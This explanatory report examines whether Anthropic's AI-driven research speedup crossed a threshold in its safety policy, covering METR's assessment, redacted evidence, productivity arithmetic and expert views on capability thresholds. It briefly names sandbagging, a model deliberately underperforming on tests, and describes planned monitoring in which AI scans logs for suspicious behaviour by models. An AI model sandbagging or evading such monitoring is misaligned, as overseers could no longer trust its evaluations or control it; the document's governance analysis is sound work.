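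Some reported productivity gains are also hard to believe if taken literally. Anthropic reported a gain of about fourfold in its card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one straightforward reading, AI would be as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

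For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff and had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. The first assesses one model, whereas the second relies on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. Anthropic's policy allows this because the second route to meeting the threshold applies when the company observes *or expects* a doubling.

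### METR's assessment of the pace at Anthropic

Five days before that filing, METR published its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

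METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were close to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the results vary with the method:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
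|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across alternative methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The choice of models also affects the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. People outside the company cannot test those models.

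METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Anthropic therefore seems to have roughly doubled its pace while its models were still limited at the central research work.

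Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

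There are other reasons to treat the assessment with some caution. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

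AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's own claim covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to wider abilities uncertain.

### Why overall progress differs from a set of tasks

A model can pass every test of a research skill without doubling the pace of research. If a project takes four days of writing code and six days of waiting for experiments to run, an agent that writes perfect code instantly cuts the project from ten days to six, making it only 1.67 times as fast. Agents that help a little at every stage, however, could double the pace without completing any project alone.

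This is one reason counts of output are a poor guide. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but its *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Kwa, who works at METR, notes that some colleagues disagree.

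Anthropic's policy distinguishes between doubling researchers' productivity and doubling the pace of progress. In the policy's example of the second, training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, which together make a ninefold improvement. Two such years would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement, so the pace has doubled if the company achieves that in one year.

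If training compute still only triples, better algorithms must supply the remaining 27-fold improvement, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3³) in one. Cotra (2026) therefore estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times faster than normal. Cotra uses a range of two to three because it is uncertain how much of the speedup comes from AI.

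Researchers must be sped up even more than that, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If the computing power for experiments is unchanged, doubling the rate of progress requires four times as much effective labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the current speedup of researchers at around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

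The agreement between those two figures is not strong evidence for either. The staff's estimates have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, and Cotra says much higher or lower figures are plausible. The calculation is more useful for showing how a seemingly modest change in overall progress could require a very large change in researchers' daily work. Testing one task at a time might miss that change or wrongly suggest it had occurred.

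Measuring overall progress is also difficult. It requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI and deciding how much of the increase AI caused. Anthropic's measurement relies on benchmarks, which METR notes are increasingly saturated. Benchmarks also reveal faster progress late, after researchers have built the better models. Anthropic admitted to investors that in the past it had not noticed a significant acceleration until after it happened.

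### Fixed cut-offs and overall judgement

A company using a fixed cut-off might promise to add safeguards if a model passes 80% of a published set of research tasks. Outsiders can rerun the tasks, and the company cannot easily change its standard after seeing the result. But the rule would trigger too early if the tasks are easier than real research, and it would become uninformative once every new model passes.

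According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's earliest policy matched levels of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current policy instead calls for a strong argument that the risks are low. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

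An overall judgement can draw on interviews and internal forecasts as well as test scores, which helps when the tests have saturated. The August risk report shows the drawback. Its public version said that AI was speeding up research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures.

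In the policy's example, 1.97 times the normal pace would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year, compared with 81-fold if the pace exactly doubled. No available measurement could reliably distinguish the two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. Cotra, who also works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, judged from the November assessment that Anthropic had now crossed it.

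Small differences in wording can decide such a close case. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said that internal measures showed no sustained "AI-attributable 2× acceleration". If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. That would fail a test requiring AI by itself to double the pace, but it could pass the test in Anthropic's policy, which requires a doubling that is plausibly due in substantial part to automation.

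*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* raises a similar objection about discretion, arguing that OpenAI should not certify itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), but none for self-improvement. The essay also calls for a clearer definition of a superhuman research scientist. Outside evaluation would help whether a developer relies on a fixed test or on judgement, since someone has to check that the test is sound or the judgement reasonable.

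*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covered 98 statements and had 166 participants out of 379 experts invited. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and that accounted for uncertainty. They also worried that companies might underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

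The survey leaves open the choice between fixed cut-offs and overall judgement, because the experts also saw current model evaluations as an obstacle to setting capability thresholds. They disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds, and some doubted that thresholds were an appropriate tool. The survey, from autumn 2024, did not directly ask whether thresholds were appropriate, so its results may overstate support for them.

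Most of the experts did agree that a company should tell the public when it crosses a threshold. Anthropic disclosed its decision in the investor filing, but Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages two days later. Anthropic also did not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. A forecast is harder for an outside evaluator to check than an acceleration that has already happened, particularly when the company withholds the figures behind the forecast.

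The effect of the decision is also unclear. According to Zinner, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" when it announced that it had met the threshold. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. The measures planned for this threshold include ambitious security research and logging all critical AI development, with AI searching the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also plans to report its progress and have an outside expert review the reports.

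The policy also suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger less demanding safeguards. A company could use a fixed test as an early warning and reserve overall judgement for decisions that no single test can settle. For instance, it might start logging all its agents' research once they pass a set of week-long tasks, without waiting for agreement on whether progress has doubled.
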